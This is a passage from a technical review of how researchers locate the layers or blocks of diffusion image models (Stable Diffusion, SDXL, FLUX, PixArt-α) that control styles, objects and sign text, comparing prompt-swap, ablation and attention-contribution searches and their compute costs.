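3. Do the same for the other prompts, and average the CLIP score that measures how much of Van Gogh is left.
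4. Move the window along by one layer and repeat, until it reaches the end of the network.
5. Pick the window with the lowest average score.
6. Compare different values of m, and keep the smallest one that removes the style well enough.

Let y be the original prompt and y′ the replacement. In the notation used earlier for cross-attention, a window that starts at layer j computes

$$K_l=W_K^{(l)}\,\tau(y'),\qquad V_l=W_V^{(l)}\,\tau(y')\qquad\text{for } j\le l<j+m$$

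and every other layer uses τ(y) as usual. If x_i is the image for prompt i under this swap, the search minimises

$$s_m(j)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{CLIP}\big(x_i^{(j,m)},\,\text{concept}\big)$$

over j. The weights stay as they were, and the two prompts only have to go through the text encoder once.

A wider window is more likely to remove the style but locates it less precisely. With m = 16, the whole U-Net receives "a painting", so Van Gogh's style is certain to disappear, but the result doesn't show which layers produced it. With m = 1, the other 15 layers may supply enough of the style to hide the effect. Widening the window helps only if the layers involved are neighbours. Basu and colleagues describe using a threshold to choose m but give no number for it. In practice they choose the m at which the CLIP score levels off, so another researcher could reasonably pick a window one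 layer wider or narrower from the same curve.

The choice of replacement prompt also affects the result. If the original is "a house in the style of Van Gogh" and the replacement is "a painting", the layers in the window lose the house as well as the style. "A painting of a house" would be a better match, because any change in the image would be easier to attribute to the missing style.

To check the selected layers, Basu and colleagues showed 132 pairs of images to five raters, and report that 92.58% confirmed the result. This figure probably counts individual ratings, since five ratings per pair make 660, and 611 of 660 is 92.58%. Any rating above 1 on a scale from 1 to 5 counted as confirmation, so a slight weakening of the concept could count as much as its complete disappearance.

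All the pairs came from the layers that LocoGen had selected. The check is good evidence that people can see the effect of the swap and that the CLIP score reflects a visible change. It is much weaker evidence about location, because the raters never judged swaps at other layers. Including a few dozen pairs from randomly chosen windows would have made it a much better test of location.

### Direct and indirect effects

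Basu and colleagues describe the difference between the two methods as one between direct and indirect effects. To measure a direct effect, a researcher changes a layer in an otherwise normal run and sees how much the output changes. To measure an indirect effect, the researcher restores a layer in a corrupted run and sees how much the output recovers. If S is the score for the concept, then

$$\mathrm{direct}(l)=S(\text{normal})-S(\text{normal, }l\text{ changed})$$

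$$\mathrm{indirect}(l)=S(\text{corrupted, }l\text{ restored})-S(\text{corrupted})$$

The word "direct" can mislead readers who know it from statistics. In causal mediation analysis, which causal tracing is based on, a direct effect bypasses the component under study. The effect of a prompt swap instead passes through the changed layers and then every layer after them.

The two measurements can disagree even when both are perfectly accurate. Suppose a style depends on two layers, E and F, and the researcher tests only E:

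| How the model produces the style | Change E in a normal run | Restore E in a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| Either E or F is enough | The style stays | The style returns |
| E and F are both necessary | The style disappears | The style does not return |

Only the indirect effect reveals E in the first case, and only the direct effect reveals it in the second. A layer can therefore look crucial in one search and irrelevant in the other, even when both are done correctly.

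This may explain why causal tracing found cross-attention mostly unimportant in Stable Diffusion, even though LocoGen removes concepts by changing the text input to a few cross-attention layers. When a researcher restores only one cross-attention layer, the other 15 still receive noise, and one layer may not be enough to overcome them. But removing the concept's text from that layer and its neighbours can still spoil the style.

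The methods also manipulate different things, so they would probably disagree somewhat even in a model without such interactions. Tracing copies a layer's whole output, including any image content the clean run had already produced, while LocoGen changes only the layer's text input. Tracing also uses random noise as its damaged prompt, which the network never received as a prompt in training, whereas LocoGen uses an ordinary prompt, "a painting".

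The direct effect is the more relevant of the two for removing a concept, because the edit will also change a few layers in a model that otherwise works normally. Knowing that a layer can restore Van Gogh's style in a corrupted run is less useful if the intact model has other ways of producing that style.

### What a prompt swap finds and what it misses

A prompt swap disrupts the model less than ablation does. Self-attention and the feed-forward networks keep running everywhere, and the cross-attention layers in the window still work as usual, but on a different text. The hypothetical block A from the previous section, which the model needs to draw anything sensible, would no longer rank first for that reason alone. It would have a large effect only if the concept's text entered there.

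Later layers also receive more familiar inputs, though not entirely familiar ones, since every layer reads the same prompt in ordinary training. The result is usually a coherent image, which makes its CLIP score easier to trust than that of a badly degraded one.

The swap also resolves the question that ablation left open. If the Van Gogh style disappears when three layers receive "a painting" instead, the Van Gogh text at those layers mattered. Editing those layers' key and value matrices changes how they process that text, so the search and the edit intervene at the same point.

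The method's main weakness is that it can miss a block that continues a style already in the image. Giving such a block the prompt "a painting" may have no effect, even though switching it off might ruin the style completely. LocoGen would then rank the block near the bottom, while ablation would rank it near the top.

The half-finished image can hide an effect in the same way. At each denoising step, the layers outside the window add a little of the concept to the latent. The layers inside the window then work on an image that shows the concept, regardless of their own prompt. The tracing experiment restored an object without any readable prompt, which shows how much information the image representation can carry.

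In SDXL, the prompt also reaches the model through the pooled prompt vector. If a researcher swaps the prompt only at certain cross-attention layers, this vector still comes from the original prompt and may contain the concept.

### Which layers decide what a sign says?

Text in an image is a good subject for localisation because software can read it and compare it with the prompt. In *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models*, Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues (2025) looked for the layers that determine this text in SDXL, DeepFloyd IF and Stable Diffusion 3.

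They start with two prompts that differ in one word, such as a source prompt for a sign that says "summer" and a target prompt for a sign that says "spring". For SDXL and DeepFloyd, they use the same kind of swap as LocoGen, giving one layer the target prompt and the others the source prompt. They call this injection. If the sign in the image now says "spring", that layer controls the word.

Stable Diffusion 3 requires another procedure. As in FLUX, joint attention changes the text representation from layer to layer, so a newly encoded prompt would be the wrong kind of input for layer 10. Staniszewski and colleagues instead do the following, which they call patching:

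1. Generate an image from the target prompt and store the keys and values that each layer computes from the text.
2. Generate an image from the source prompt.
3. At one layer, replace the text keys and values with the stored ones, leaving those for the image unchanged.
4. Measure whether the sign has the new word and whether the rest of the picture has stayed the same.

In SDXL, patching and injection would give the same result, because each layer's text keys and values depend only on the prompt and the layer's weights. In Stable Diffusion 3, they also depend on the outputs of earlier layers, where text tokens can attend to image tokens. Patching in this model is therefore partly a prompt swap and partly a restoration of hidden states, because the stored values may contain some information about the target image.

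Staniszewski and colleagues ran the search on 200 validation prompts, half for simple signs and half for more varied scenes. They read the words with the text-recognition program EasyOCR and calculated an F1 score. This score combines the share of recognised characters that belong to the intended word with the share of that word's characters that appear. They avoided multimodal models because these tended to predict the word from the rest of the picture.

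| Model | Attention layers tested | Selected layers | Parameters | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 70 | 55, 56 and 57 | 15.7 million | 0.61% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 22 | 17 | 8.9 million | 0.21% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 24 | 10 | 4.7 million | 0.23% |

In DeepFloyd and Stable Diffusion 3, one layer stood out clearly. In SDXL, the effect was more spread out across layers, which Staniszewski and colleagues attributed to the model's larger number of cross-attention layers and its weaker ability to write text.

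The paper's claim that less than 1% of the parameters influence the text in the images is too strong. The figure for SDXL counts only the key and value matrices in three layers (3 × 2 × 2,048 × 1,280, or about 15.7 million parameters). It leaves out the rest of those layers and all the layers that turn the chosen word into letters on a sign. The experiment shows that this small part largely determines which word appears, but drawing the word surely takes much more of the network.

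A test with different numbers of layers in SDXL shows how sharp the location is. In the table below, SSIM measures how similar the picture is to the original, with 1.00 for an identical image:

| Layers that read the target prompt | SSIM | F1 for the old word | F1 for the new word |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| 55 | 0.92 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 55 and 56 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 55 to 57 | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
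| ten layers, 54 to 63 | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| thirty layers, 34 to 63 | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| all 70 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.34 |

The score for the new word starts at 0.19 because unrelated words share some letters, and it should not exceed 0.34, the score SDXL reaches when every layer receives the target prompt. Three layers raise it to 0.32, which is 87% of the way from 0.19 to 0.34. Layer 55 alone weakens the old word a little but hardly produces the new one, so a search based only on the new word's score would have missed its contribution to the group.

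Editing ten layers works about as well as editing three and does almost no extra damage to the picture. If the layers are numbered in order of computation, layers 54 to 63 are a single attention module, the last coarse one in the upsampling path. Finding the right module would then have been nearly as good as finding the right three layers for this kind of edit. Editing thirty layers, which by the same numbering make up the whole coarse stage of the upsampling path, does substantial damage.

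Staniszewski and colleagues also tested whether the selected layers use anything in the prompt besides the word. They gave these layers a prompt with a different word and a different setting, such as a paper letter instead of a book cover. In SDXL, the new word appeared, but the picture kept its original setting. Its similarity to that setting was 0.727 before the swap and 0.724 after it. The result was the same in DeepFloyd.

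The results for Stable Diffusion 3 are less consistent. Similarity to the original setting fell from 0.675 to 0.599 when only the word changed, but was 0.684 when both the word and the setting changed. It would be strange for the smaller change to reduce similarity more, so this is probably noise or a misprint. The test is still stronger evidence of specialisation than LocoGen's human check, because it measures whether the selected layers also change something they shouldn't.

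The timing of the swap also has some effect. The early denoising steps settle the general layout, so Staniszewski and colleagues tried starting the swap after the first four of 50 steps in SDXL and the first two of 28 in Stable Diffusion 3. On their test prompts, the later start preserved the picture a little better but didn't always improve the text. For simple signs in Stable Diffusion 3, the text's F1 score fell from 0.68 to 0.53, even though they report that a later start improves both the text and the preservation of the picture.

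A prompt swap can also be the intervention, with no change to the weights. Staniszewski and colleagues took 400 prompts that asked for offensive words in the image and gave only the selected layers a harmless version of each. In Stable Diffusion 3, the text in the resulting images had an average toxicity score of 0.018. Giving the harmless prompt to the whole model lowered the score only slightly further, to 0.015, but changed the rest of the picture much more. Negative prompting, which specifies what the model should avoid, left the score at 0.407.

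The difference showed in pictures of an angry young man holding a sign. When the entire model received the polite wording, his face became more neutral too. When only layer 10 received it, the words on the sign changed but he generally still looked upset, though in some pictures his anger shifted towards fear.

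## Do methods and models agree on where a concept is?

Zarei and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that localisation has no benchmark with known right answers. Agreement between independent searches is therefore one of the better reasons to trust any of them. In U-Nets, the searches agree on the approximate location more often than on the exact layer.

The widest comparison is in LocoGen, where Basu and colleagues ran this prompt swap on five models. They looked for styles (artists such as Van Gogh and Monet), objects (mostly characters such as Snoopy and R2-D2) and "facts". For a fact, the original prompt might be "the British Monarch" and the replacement "Prince Charles", and the best window is the one where the swap makes him appear. The table gives the first cross-attention layer of each window.

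| Model | Style | Objects | Facts | Layers in the window (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| OpenJourney | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| SDXL | 45 | 15 | 45 | style 3, objects 5, facts 3 or 5 |
| DeepFloyd IF | varies | varies | varies | 3 |

The paper gives inconsistent values for some window sizes. For version 2.1, the main text gives m = 2 for style, while a figure caption and the appendix give 3. For facts in SDXL, the text gives 3 and the caption 5. The starting layers are consistent throughout.

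The windows for facts have better support than those for style. When people rated LocoGen's results, 87% of the ratings for facts were 4 or 5 out of 5, compared with 62% for objects and 38% for style. Only 14% of the style ratings were 5. Swapping the prompt at layers 8 and 9 evidently weakens Van Gogh's style but often leaves much of it, so other layers probably supply some of the style.

### Which module is layer 8?

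LocoGen and single-block ablation both have results for the Stable Diffusion 1.5 architecture. To compare them, a reader has to know which module LocoGen's "layer 8" belongs to. The appendix of the LocoGen paper shows that layers are numbered in the order of computation, but the paper doesn't state whether the numbering starts at 0 or 1.

Counting from 1 looks more likely. The pseudocode starts at 1, and in one experiment Basu and colleagues widen a window that begins at layer 8 until it covers nine layers. With 16 layers numbered from 1, that window runs from 8 to 16. Numbered from 0, the last layer is 15 and only eight layers would fit. On the other side, the appendix numbers the key and value matrices from 0 to 31. The paper is also loose about such details, since the loop in the pseudocode stops one window short of the range in the text. The question is therefore still open, and it shifts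 every window by one module:

| Search | Objects | Style |
|---|---|---|
| LocoGen, counted from 0 | mid_block, up.1.0 | up.1.1, up.1.2 |
| LocoGen, counted from 1 | down.2.1, mid_block | up.1.0, up.1.1 |
| Single-block ablation | up.1.1 | up.1.2 |

Under either count, the middle block is in LocoGen's object window and up.1.1 is in its style window. But Cywiński and Deja chose up.1.1 for objects. If the count starts at 1, LocoGen's style window also excludes up.1.2, the module they chose for style.

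### Why the prompt swap and the ablation differ

The prompt swap finds only the layers where a concept's text enters, while the ablation can also find modules that develop the concept later. Suppose the text "Snoopy" enters mainly at the middle block, where the grid is only 8 × 8, and up.1.1 forms his shape on a 16 × 16 grid. A prompt swap would then identify the middle block, and an ablation would identify up.1.1. This would also fit Cywiński and Deja's observation that without up.1.1, objects were still present but badly drawn.

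Similarly, the text for a style could enter around up.1.1, with up.1.2 then doing much of the later processing. If so, removing up.1.1 should damage style as well as objects, because removing the whole module also removes the cross-attention layer through which the style text enters. Cywiński and Deja describe only the damage to objects, so their published results neither confirm nor rule this out.

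"Object" also means different things in the two studies. For Snoopy, the replacement prompt is "dog", so the swap can succeed even if the picture still shows a dog. The objects in UnlearnCanvas are categories, such as dogs, trees and waterfalls. The layers that make a dog look like Snoopy may differ from those that make it look like a dog. The styles differ less, since both sets include Van Gogh, but UnlearnCanvas also has styles like Cartoon and Bricks that no single artist defines.

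LocoGen's scoring is also a reason not to read much into a difference of one layer. The algorithm compares each image with the full original prompt, so when the replacement for "a house in the style of Van Gogh" is just "a painting", a window could score well partly because the image no longer shows a house. This probably doesn't fully explain the result for version 1.5, because the style and object searches picked different windows.

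The UnlearnCanvas model's fine-tuning seems a less likely cause, because OpenJourney is also fine-tuned and has the same windows as version 1.5. It is still possible, because the UnlearnCanvas model was fine-tuned on exactly the styles and objects in the test. Running both searches on one model, with the same prompts and score, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the search methods.

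They mostly agree on the order, with objects before style. This holds in LocoGen's results for version 1.5 and SDXL and in the ablation, but in version 2.1 both start at the same layer. Cywiński and Deja also found a similar order in time. When they classified images from autoencoder features, the accuracy for style began to rise only around step 30 of 100, later than for objects.

Later papers make the choice of up.1.1 and up.1.2 look better established than it is. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) takes both blocks from Cywiński and Deja without a new search. *PEAK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an ablation with the same outcome, but its wording is so close to Cywiński and Deja's that it is hard to count as an independent replication. Only a new search with published scores for every block would add much evidence.

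*Disentangled Sparse Representations* departs from this pattern when it removes combinations of a style and an object, for which it trains an autoencoder on up.1.1, the "object block". This choice makes sense only if that block's output also carries information about style, as LocoGen's style window would suggest.

### SDXL gives the clearest agreement

The uncertainty about counting does not matter in SDXL, because each coarse attention module has ten cross-attention layers. A third kind of evidence comes from *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026), an erasure method for SDXL-Turbo (a version of SDXL that needs very few denoising steps). It describes the roles of four modules, building on work by Surkov and colleagues, who trained sparse autoencoders on what each module adds to the image representation. The table compares these roles with the results of prompt swaps. This comparison assumes that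 the layer numbers follow the order of computation in SDXL as well.

| Module | Layers from 0 | Layers from 1 | Prompt swaps | Autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 14–23 | 15–24 | objects (15–19) | overall composition |
| mid.0 | 24–33 | 25–34 | | low-level semantics |
| up.0.0 | 34–43 | 35–44 | | structural details |
| up.0.1 | 44–53 | 45–54 | style (45–47), facts (from 45) | colour and style |
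| up.0.2 | 54–63 | 55–64 | text on signs (55–57) | |

The closest match in this literature is for style. LocoGen's style window falls inside up.0.1 under either count, and the autoencoder features point to the same module. This could be luck, since up.0.1 holds ten of the 70 layers and a randomly placed window would land there roughly one time in seven. But the two methods have little in common, since LocoGen changes the layers' input and the autoencoders describe the module's output.

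The match is looser for objects. Composition differs from whether the picture shows Snoopy or an ordinary dog, although the choice of main object surely affects composition. The autoencoder description also covers only four of SDXL's 11 modules, so others may have similar roles.

Facts are harder to locate. They share a window with objects in version 1.5 and with style in SDXL, but have their own in version 2.1. Most of the evidence is about people's identities, and a face may depend on finer detail than Snoopy does. The human ratings include only a couple of facts, and it is also quite possible that "facts" isn't a natural category for these models.

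Whether a concept looks concentrated or spread out depends on the test as well as the model. Using causal tracing, Basu and colleagues found that about 5% of the layers in SDXL could restore a concept on their own, far fewer than in the Stable Diffusion models, so SDXL looks concentrated under both causal tracing and the prompt swap. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the prompt swap identifies a window of two layers, but tracing identifies causal states across much of the network.

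### What moves a location

OpenJourney is a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on images from Midjourney, another image generator. Its windows start at the same layers as those of version 1.5. Basu and colleagues take this as a sign that the location depends more on the architecture than on the training data.

This conclusion goes too far. OpenJourney was fine-tuned from a trained model, and fine-tuning usually changes weights only modestly, so the locations may have carried over from the original. A better test would compare two networks with the same architecture that were trained separately. Versions 1.5 and 2.1 come close, since their U-Nets are similar. Between them, the window for objects moves from layer 6 to layer 8, and the window for facts moves from layer 6 to layer 7. Basu and colleagues suggest that version 2.1's different text encoder may be responsible. The OpenJourney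 result supports a narrower conclusion, that someone who fine-tunes a model can probably keep using the locations found in the original after a quick check.

DeepFloyd is a difficult case because the layers that control a concept change with the prompt. Using windows of three layers, Basu and colleagues could control Van Gogh's style with the window starting at layer 12 and Monet's with the one starting at layer 16. They could change the British monarch with the window starting at layer 6 and the President of the United States with the one starting at layer 12. The network has 22 cross-attention layers, and the windows in each pair don't overlap. This suggests that it would be a mistake to assume DeepFloyd has a single "style block", though the evidence consists only of example images for a few prompts.

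The contrast with Stable Diffusion may be smaller than it looks. LocoGen averages the score over many prompts and returns one window, even if another would have worked better for some artists. The appendix shows that the styles of Van Gogh and Monet both respond at layer 8 in version 1.5, so one window seems to suit these two, but hundreds of other artists were not tested.

Artists who share a layer may still depend on different parts of it. In version 1.5, Basu and colleagues ranked the 1,280 entries in the key and value vectors by how much they differed between prompts with and without an artist's name. Switching off the top 50 entries weakened the style, and switching off the top 100 weakened it more, but the images also got worse. They suggest this is probably because the same entries carry other information about the picture.

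### How far a concept spreads in a diffusion transformer

Zarei and colleagues tested much more thoroughly whether one location fits a whole category. Their dataset has 1,108 artists, 50 violent or sexual subjects, 40 animals, 31 copyrighted characters, 30 celebrities and 20 famous places. They rank the blocks of a diffusion transformer by attention contribution, which measures how much the concept's tokens add to the image representation. They then give the top K blocks a neutral prompt and check whether the concept still appears. The chosen blocks don't have to be adjacent, unlike those in a LocoGen window.

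In PixArt-α, which has 28 blocks, most styles disappear quickly:

| Blocks with the neutral prompt (K) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists still recognisable | 156 | 109 | 32 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Four blocks are enough for 124 of the 156 artists, or about 80%, and six are enough for 95%. According to the paper, Picasso typically takes six to eight blocks and Van Gogh about 12. Van Gogh, the standard example in this field, is therefore one of the least typical artists in the set. A researcher who chose the number of blocks based on Van Gogh would include far more of the network than most artists require.

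The exact numbers depend on when a style counts as gone. The appendix gives average CSD scores for five artists:

| Artist | K = 0 | K = 4 | K = 8 | K = 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| James Turrell | 0.836 | 0.754 | 0.744 | 0.733 |
| Patrick Caulfield | 0.901 | 0.779 | 0.765 | 0.734 |
| Pablo Picasso | 0.859 | 0.818 | 0.762 | 0.748 |
| Claude Monet | 0.853 | 0.828 | 0.802 | 0.773 |
| Vincent van Gogh | 0.853 | 0.832 | 0.798 | 0.753 |

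At the stated threshold of 0.82, four blocks would already be enough to remove Picasso's style, and eight to remove Van Gogh's. The larger block counts in the text fit a stricter threshold, somewhere below 0.80. The ranking of the artists depends less on the threshold. With four blocks, Turrell's score falls by 0.08 and Caulfield's by 0.12, while Monet's and Van Gogh's fall by little more than 0.02.

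K is also only an upper limit on how many blocks a style needs. It counts blocks in ranked order, so if an important block ranks twelfth, K is 12 even if a different set of five would have been enough. A high K can mean that the style is spread across many blocks, or that attention contribution ranks its blocks badly.

Zarei and colleagues propose that simple, abstract styles are found in fewer blocks than detailed, textured ones. Turrell and Caulfield fit this as examples of simple styles, and Monet and Van Gogh fit it as examples of detailed ones. The wider evidence is weak, because it comes from asking GPT-4o whether the groups of artists matched known features of their styles, and a language model can find a plausible theme in almost any group of painters. Fame could also explain the pattern, and would be worth testing. Training data probably contain far more Van Gogh than Caulfield,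 and more exposure might lead the diffusion model to use a style in more blocks.

The differences between categories are clearest in FLUX. Swapping the prompt in two of its 57 blocks noticeably lowers the CLIP score for copyrighted characters. Places and celebrities also become hard to recognise after far fewer swaps than animals, which remain recognisable even when many blocks receive the neutral prompt. One plausible reason is that a character depends on a few distinctive details. Batman without his mask and emblem is a man in a dark suit, whereas a giraffe is recognisable from its outline. If so, part of the difference comes from how easily a partial change makes each concept unrecognisable, and animals may be spread across fewer blocks than the test suggests.

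The pattern for characters doesn't carry over to the other two transformers, where two blocks have less effect. In SANA, most concepts rely on the same narrow set of blocks. In PixArt-α, the selected blocks vary more, though some recur often. SANA's result is hard to quantify because its block count is uncertain. Zarei and colleagues drew these maps from the top 40% of each model's blocks, which would be four blocks out of ten but eight out of twenty. The length of the SANA plots is only weak evidence for twenty, since the FLUX plots stop at 22 of 57 blocks, or 39%, instead of about half.

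Work on other transformers gives no reason to expect a concept to be in the same blocks in every model. In *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing*, Shin, Hwang and colleagues (2025) studied FLUX.1 and several versions of Stable Diffusion 3, which range from 24 to 57 blocks. For 100 prompts, they compared each block's map of the attention between a word and the image with the object's outline from a segmentation model, and picked the five blocks in each network that matched best. The very early and the late blocks gave noisier maps in all the models, but they found no other strong common trend. Even within one of the larger models, smoothing the maps changed the ranking of the blocks.

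Those five blocks are good for locating the giraffe in the picture, but they didn't necessarily put it there, because a block can follow an outline that earlier blocks and denoising steps have already produced.

Stable Diffusion 3 is one of the few transformers with results from two kinds of intervention, but the results are again hard to compare because the two papers may number layers differently. Staniszewski and colleagues find that layer 10 determines the text on a sign. Avrahami and colleagues, who count from zero, identify four vital layers, the last of which is layer 9. If Staniszewski and colleagues also count from zero, their layer 10 is not vital, and removing it changes the average image little. If they count from one, their layer 10 is the last vital layer. Publishing the module's name in the code, as Cywiński and Deja do, would avoid this ambiguity.

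## What does the search cost, and what can replace it?

Nearly all of the compute in a search goes to generating images, so comparing several searches on one model is practical when they test single blocks. Compute becomes an obstacle when researchers want to test sets of blocks, repeat the search for hundreds of concepts, or try a compute-heavy edit at every block. Some methods avoid most of the work by estimating the importance of every block from a single set of images.

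### Counting the denoising steps

An ablation or a prompt swap needs a full set of images for every candidate, meaning every block or window under test. With C candidates, P prompts, S seeds and T denoising steps per image, the search takes

$$C\times P\times S\times T$$

steps, plus another P × S × T for the baseline. For the 16 attention modules of Stable Diffusion 1.5, 20 prompts and 5 seeds make 1,600 images. At 50 steps each, that is 80,000 denoising steps. The baseline adds 100 images and 5,000 steps. Guidance doubles this to 170,000 runs of the network.

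Searching a model with more blocks doesn't always take more steps. Avrahami and colleagues' search through FLUX took only 54,720 steps because they used few steps per image. But each step required much more computation, since FLUX has 12 billion parameters, about 14 times as many as the U-Net of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

Searching in two rounds requires fewer images. A researcher could generate 10 images for each of the 16 modules, then 100 for each of the four that look most important, for a total of 560 instead of 1,600. However, the right module could miss the top four in the first round, because the standard error with 10 images is about three times as large as with 100.

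### From single layers to sets of layers

In SDXL, a window of m adjacent cross-attention layers can start at 70 − m + 1 places, which gives 68 windows of three. Windows of every length from 1 to 70 add up to 70 × 71 / 2 = 2,485. The numbers grow much faster if the layers don't have to be neighbours. The table assumes 100 images per candidate and five seconds per image, which is only a round figure for illustration:

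| Candidates in SDXL | Number | Images | Time on one graphics card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single layers | 70 | 7,000 | 10 hours |
| Windows of three | 68 | 6,800 | 9 hours |
| Windows of every length | 2,485 | 248,500 | 14 days |
| Any three layers | 54,740 | 5.5 million | 317 days |
| Any five layers | 12,103,014 | 1.2 billion | 192 years |

Testing only adjacent layers makes the search feasible, but it covers one in 805 of the possible sets of three. It would miss a style that depends on layers 15, 46 and 60, for example. The restriction is also rather arbitrary in a U-Net. The first and last cross-attention layers of SDXL are 69 places apart in the order of computation, so no short window contains both, yet they work on grids of the same size and a skip connection carries output from the first layer's stage to the last layer's.

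A faster alternative is to build the set one layer at a time. The researcher finds the best single layer, keeps it, and then tests each remaining layer together with it. For three layers, this takes 70 + 69 + 68 = 207 sets of images instead of 54,740. But the search can miss two layers that can replace each other, because each has little effect when tested alone.

### Acting on the choice can cost far more

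SAeUron needed much less compute to search for a block than to train its autoencoders. Cywiński and Deja trained them on activations from 81,600 prompts with 50 denoising steps each, a total of 4.08 million steps, or 51 times as many as in the example search above. Training then took 27 hours and 40 minutes for up.1.1 and 59 hours and 1 minute for up.1.2 on one NVIDIA RTX A5000 graphics card. The autoencoder for up.1.2 took longer mainly because it was trained for ten passes through the data instead of five. Each pass took between five and a half and six hours.

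Training an autoencoder at all 16 modules and comparing the finished edits would be the most direct test of the choice. At the same rates, this would take 18 days on that card with five passes each, or 39 days with ten. These estimates are rough because the modules differ in grid size and number of channels.

One run of the model can supply activations from all 16 modules, so the images don't have to be generated again for each one. Storage is the harder problem, and Cywiński and Deja list it among the limitations of their method. At two bytes per number, saving every activation from up.1.1 would take about 2.7 terabytes, and saving them from all 16 modules would take about 94 terabytes, mainly because the finer grids have many more positions. In practice, one would keep only a sample of the activations.

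Once trained, an autoencoder can be used for many concepts, which spreads the training compute across them. But it works much better for concepts in its training data. When Cywiński and Deja trained one on only half of the benchmark's styles, its unlearning accuracy was 99.76% for those styles and 51.00% for the others. A new concept may therefore require new training. SAeUron also makes each image about 10% slower to generate.

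*SharedSAE* (Lei and Yao, 2026) trains one autoencoder for four SDXL modules and all 50 denoising steps. It has 28.1 million parameters, compared with 104.9 million for four separate autoencoders. It leaves 40.0% of the variance in the activations unexplained, while the separate ones leave 49.2%. This comparison is not exact, because the separate autoencoders come from SDXL-Turbo and ran with a single denoising step. All four modules have 1,280 numbers per position, so the design would need changes to include SDXL's finer modules.

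Lei and Yao also checked how stable their choice of ten features per concept was. On a scale where 1 means identical sets, the average overlap was 0.811 between different groups of prompts but only 0.525 between different seeds, so about seven of the ten features stayed the same when the seeds changed. This result concerns features, not blocks, but it is a reason to be careful about using fewer seeds to reduce computation.

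*Concept Acupuncturist* uses public autoencoders, so it doesn't need to train a new one. It scores their features for the concept, uses the scores to choose a block, and then fine-tunes that block. It can only choose blocks that already have a public autoencoder.

Researchers can also skip the search and edit a place that the architecture dictates. In *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) replace the layer that passes the text encoder's output to the image-generating network. The replacement is a transcoder, a small network that imitates the layer but works through sparse features, which they can switch off. Its training data come straight from the text encoder, so collecting them requires no denoising.

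Kumar and colleagues argue that all prompt information must pass through this layer. This is plausible for a model with a single route for text, but FLUX receives the prompt both as a sequence of tokens and as a pooled vector. If a replacement were made on only one route, prompt information could still pass through the other.

### Attention contribution: one set of images for every block

Zarei and colleagues rank blocks by attention contribution, without changing any of them. For image position i and prompt token j, it is

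$$\mathrm{cont}_{i,j}=\Big\lVert\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathrm{attn}^{h}_{i,j}\,v^{h}_{j}\,W^{h}_{o}\Big\rVert_2$$

H is the number of attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention operation, each with its own matrices. In head h, attn is the weight that position i gives to token j, v is the token's value vector, and W_o converts the result back into the form of the image representation. The sum is the vector that token j adds at position i, and the double bars denote its length.

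Attention weights alone would be a poorer guide because they ignore the length of the value vectors. Suppose there is one head, and W_o leaves lengths unchanged. A token with a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.09, while a token with a weight of 0.2 and a value vector of length 2 adds one of length 0.4. The formula also sums the heads' contributions before measuring the length, so opposite contributions cancel, as they do in the model.

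The full procedure is:

1. Write prompts that contain the concept, such as "the Batman inside a snow globe". For most categories, including artists, Zarei and colleagues use 20 prompts per concept.
2. Generate the images normally, and record the contribution of the concept's tokens at every block.
3. Average over image positions, prompts and seeds to get one score per block.
4. Take the K blocks with the highest scores.
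5. Give these blocks a neutral prompt, such as "a character inside a snow globe", and check whether the concept is gone.

In FLUX, using the neutral prompt in step 5 requires one run with the original prompt and another with the neutral prompt, because the text representation changes from block to block. At the chosen blocks, Zarei and colleagues replace the original run's text input with the neutral run's.

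Each image passes through every block anyway, so ranking more blocks doesn't require more images. This matters most for large collections of concepts. With one seed per prompt, ranking PixArt-α's 28 blocks for all 1,108 artists in the dataset takes 22,160 images. Testing each block separately would take 620,480, not counting the baseline. The ranking also avoids a search through the many possible sets of blocks, since a researcher only has to choose K.

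The score measures what a block receives from the concept's tokens, but a later block may cancel that addition or not use it. The score also doesn't account for the size of the representation the vector is added to, although a vector of length 1 surely matters more to a representation of length 10 than to one of length 100. It also leaves out self-attention and feed-forward layers, which may develop a style that is already in the image.

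The formula's weights sum to one over the text tokens, as they do in PixArt-α's cross-attention. FLUX uses joint attention, in which image positions also attend to one another, so the weights on text sum to less than one, and the total can differ between blocks. Applying the formula unchanged to FLUX could therefore overrate a block that places little weight on the text.

### How close does the ranking come to an exhaustive search?

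Zarei and colleagues tested their ranking on PixArt-α's artistic styles, with K fixed at six. For comparison, they tried every window of six adjacent blocks. They let the windows wrap around from the last block to the first, which gives 28 windows instead of 23. In both cases, they swapped the prompt at the chosen blocks and measured how far the scores for the style fell:

| Blocks that receive the neutral prompt | CLIP score | Drop | CSD score | Drop |
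|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2255 | | 0.8481 | |
| Top six by attention contribution | 0.2061 | 0.0194 | 0.7781 | 0.0700 |
| Best window of six | 0.2023 | 0.0232 | 0.7669 | 0.0812 |

The attention-based ranking achieved 84% of the best window's drop in CLIP score and 86% of its drop in CSD score, a good result for a search that Zarei and colleagues describe as about 28 times faster. But the ranking could choose any of 376,740 sets of six blocks, and it did worse than the best of 28 sets of adjacent blocks. Its six highest-scoring blocks were therefore not the best six for removing style, and another set might remove it better than even the best window.

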